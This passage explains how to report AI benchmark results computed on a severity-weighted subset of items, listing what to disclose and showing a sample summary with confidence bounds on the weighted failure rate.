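Official guidance doesn't settle how small an evaluation can be. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the European Union, asks evaluators to state what an evaluation covers and excludes. It treats the use of cheaper versions as an open research question. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. NIST asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. For a subset, that means at least saying how they drew the items and whether the result applies to the benchmark or to a wider set of possible items.

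A report on a subset with severity weights should include:

- the count share and weight share for every combination of category and tier, calculated from the original list of items
- the heaviest untested items, with the reason why each went untested
- the severity weights, who set them, and the weight share under at least one other set
- each item's chance of selection, the random seed, and the spread of weight shares over repeated draws
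- the failures in each tier, with the guaranteed limit and the 95% limit on the weighted failure rate
- the number of runs per item, and the grader's error rate on severe items
- the kinds of risk that the benchmark has no items for, as far as the evaluator knows them.

The evaluator should fix the weights and the main measure before the run, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* recommends for security reviews, because someone who has seen the results can usually find weights that make them look better. Timeouts and refusals to answer should stay in the totals. If the items have to remain secret, the evaluator can publish each item's code number and weight without its text.

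For the severity-based subset with no failures, a short summary might read:

> The subset contains 100 of the benchmark's 1,000 items and 53% of its severity weight, including all 10 severe items. The model passed every item. With 95% confidence, its weighted failure rate on the benchmark is at most 2%. If we don't rely on the random draw, the limit is 47%, which is the untested items' share of the weight. On severe prompts similar to the ten tested, its failure rate could be as high as 26%.

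The same summary for the topic-matched draw with no severe item would have limits of 42% and 94%, and the evaluator would have to leave out its last sentence.
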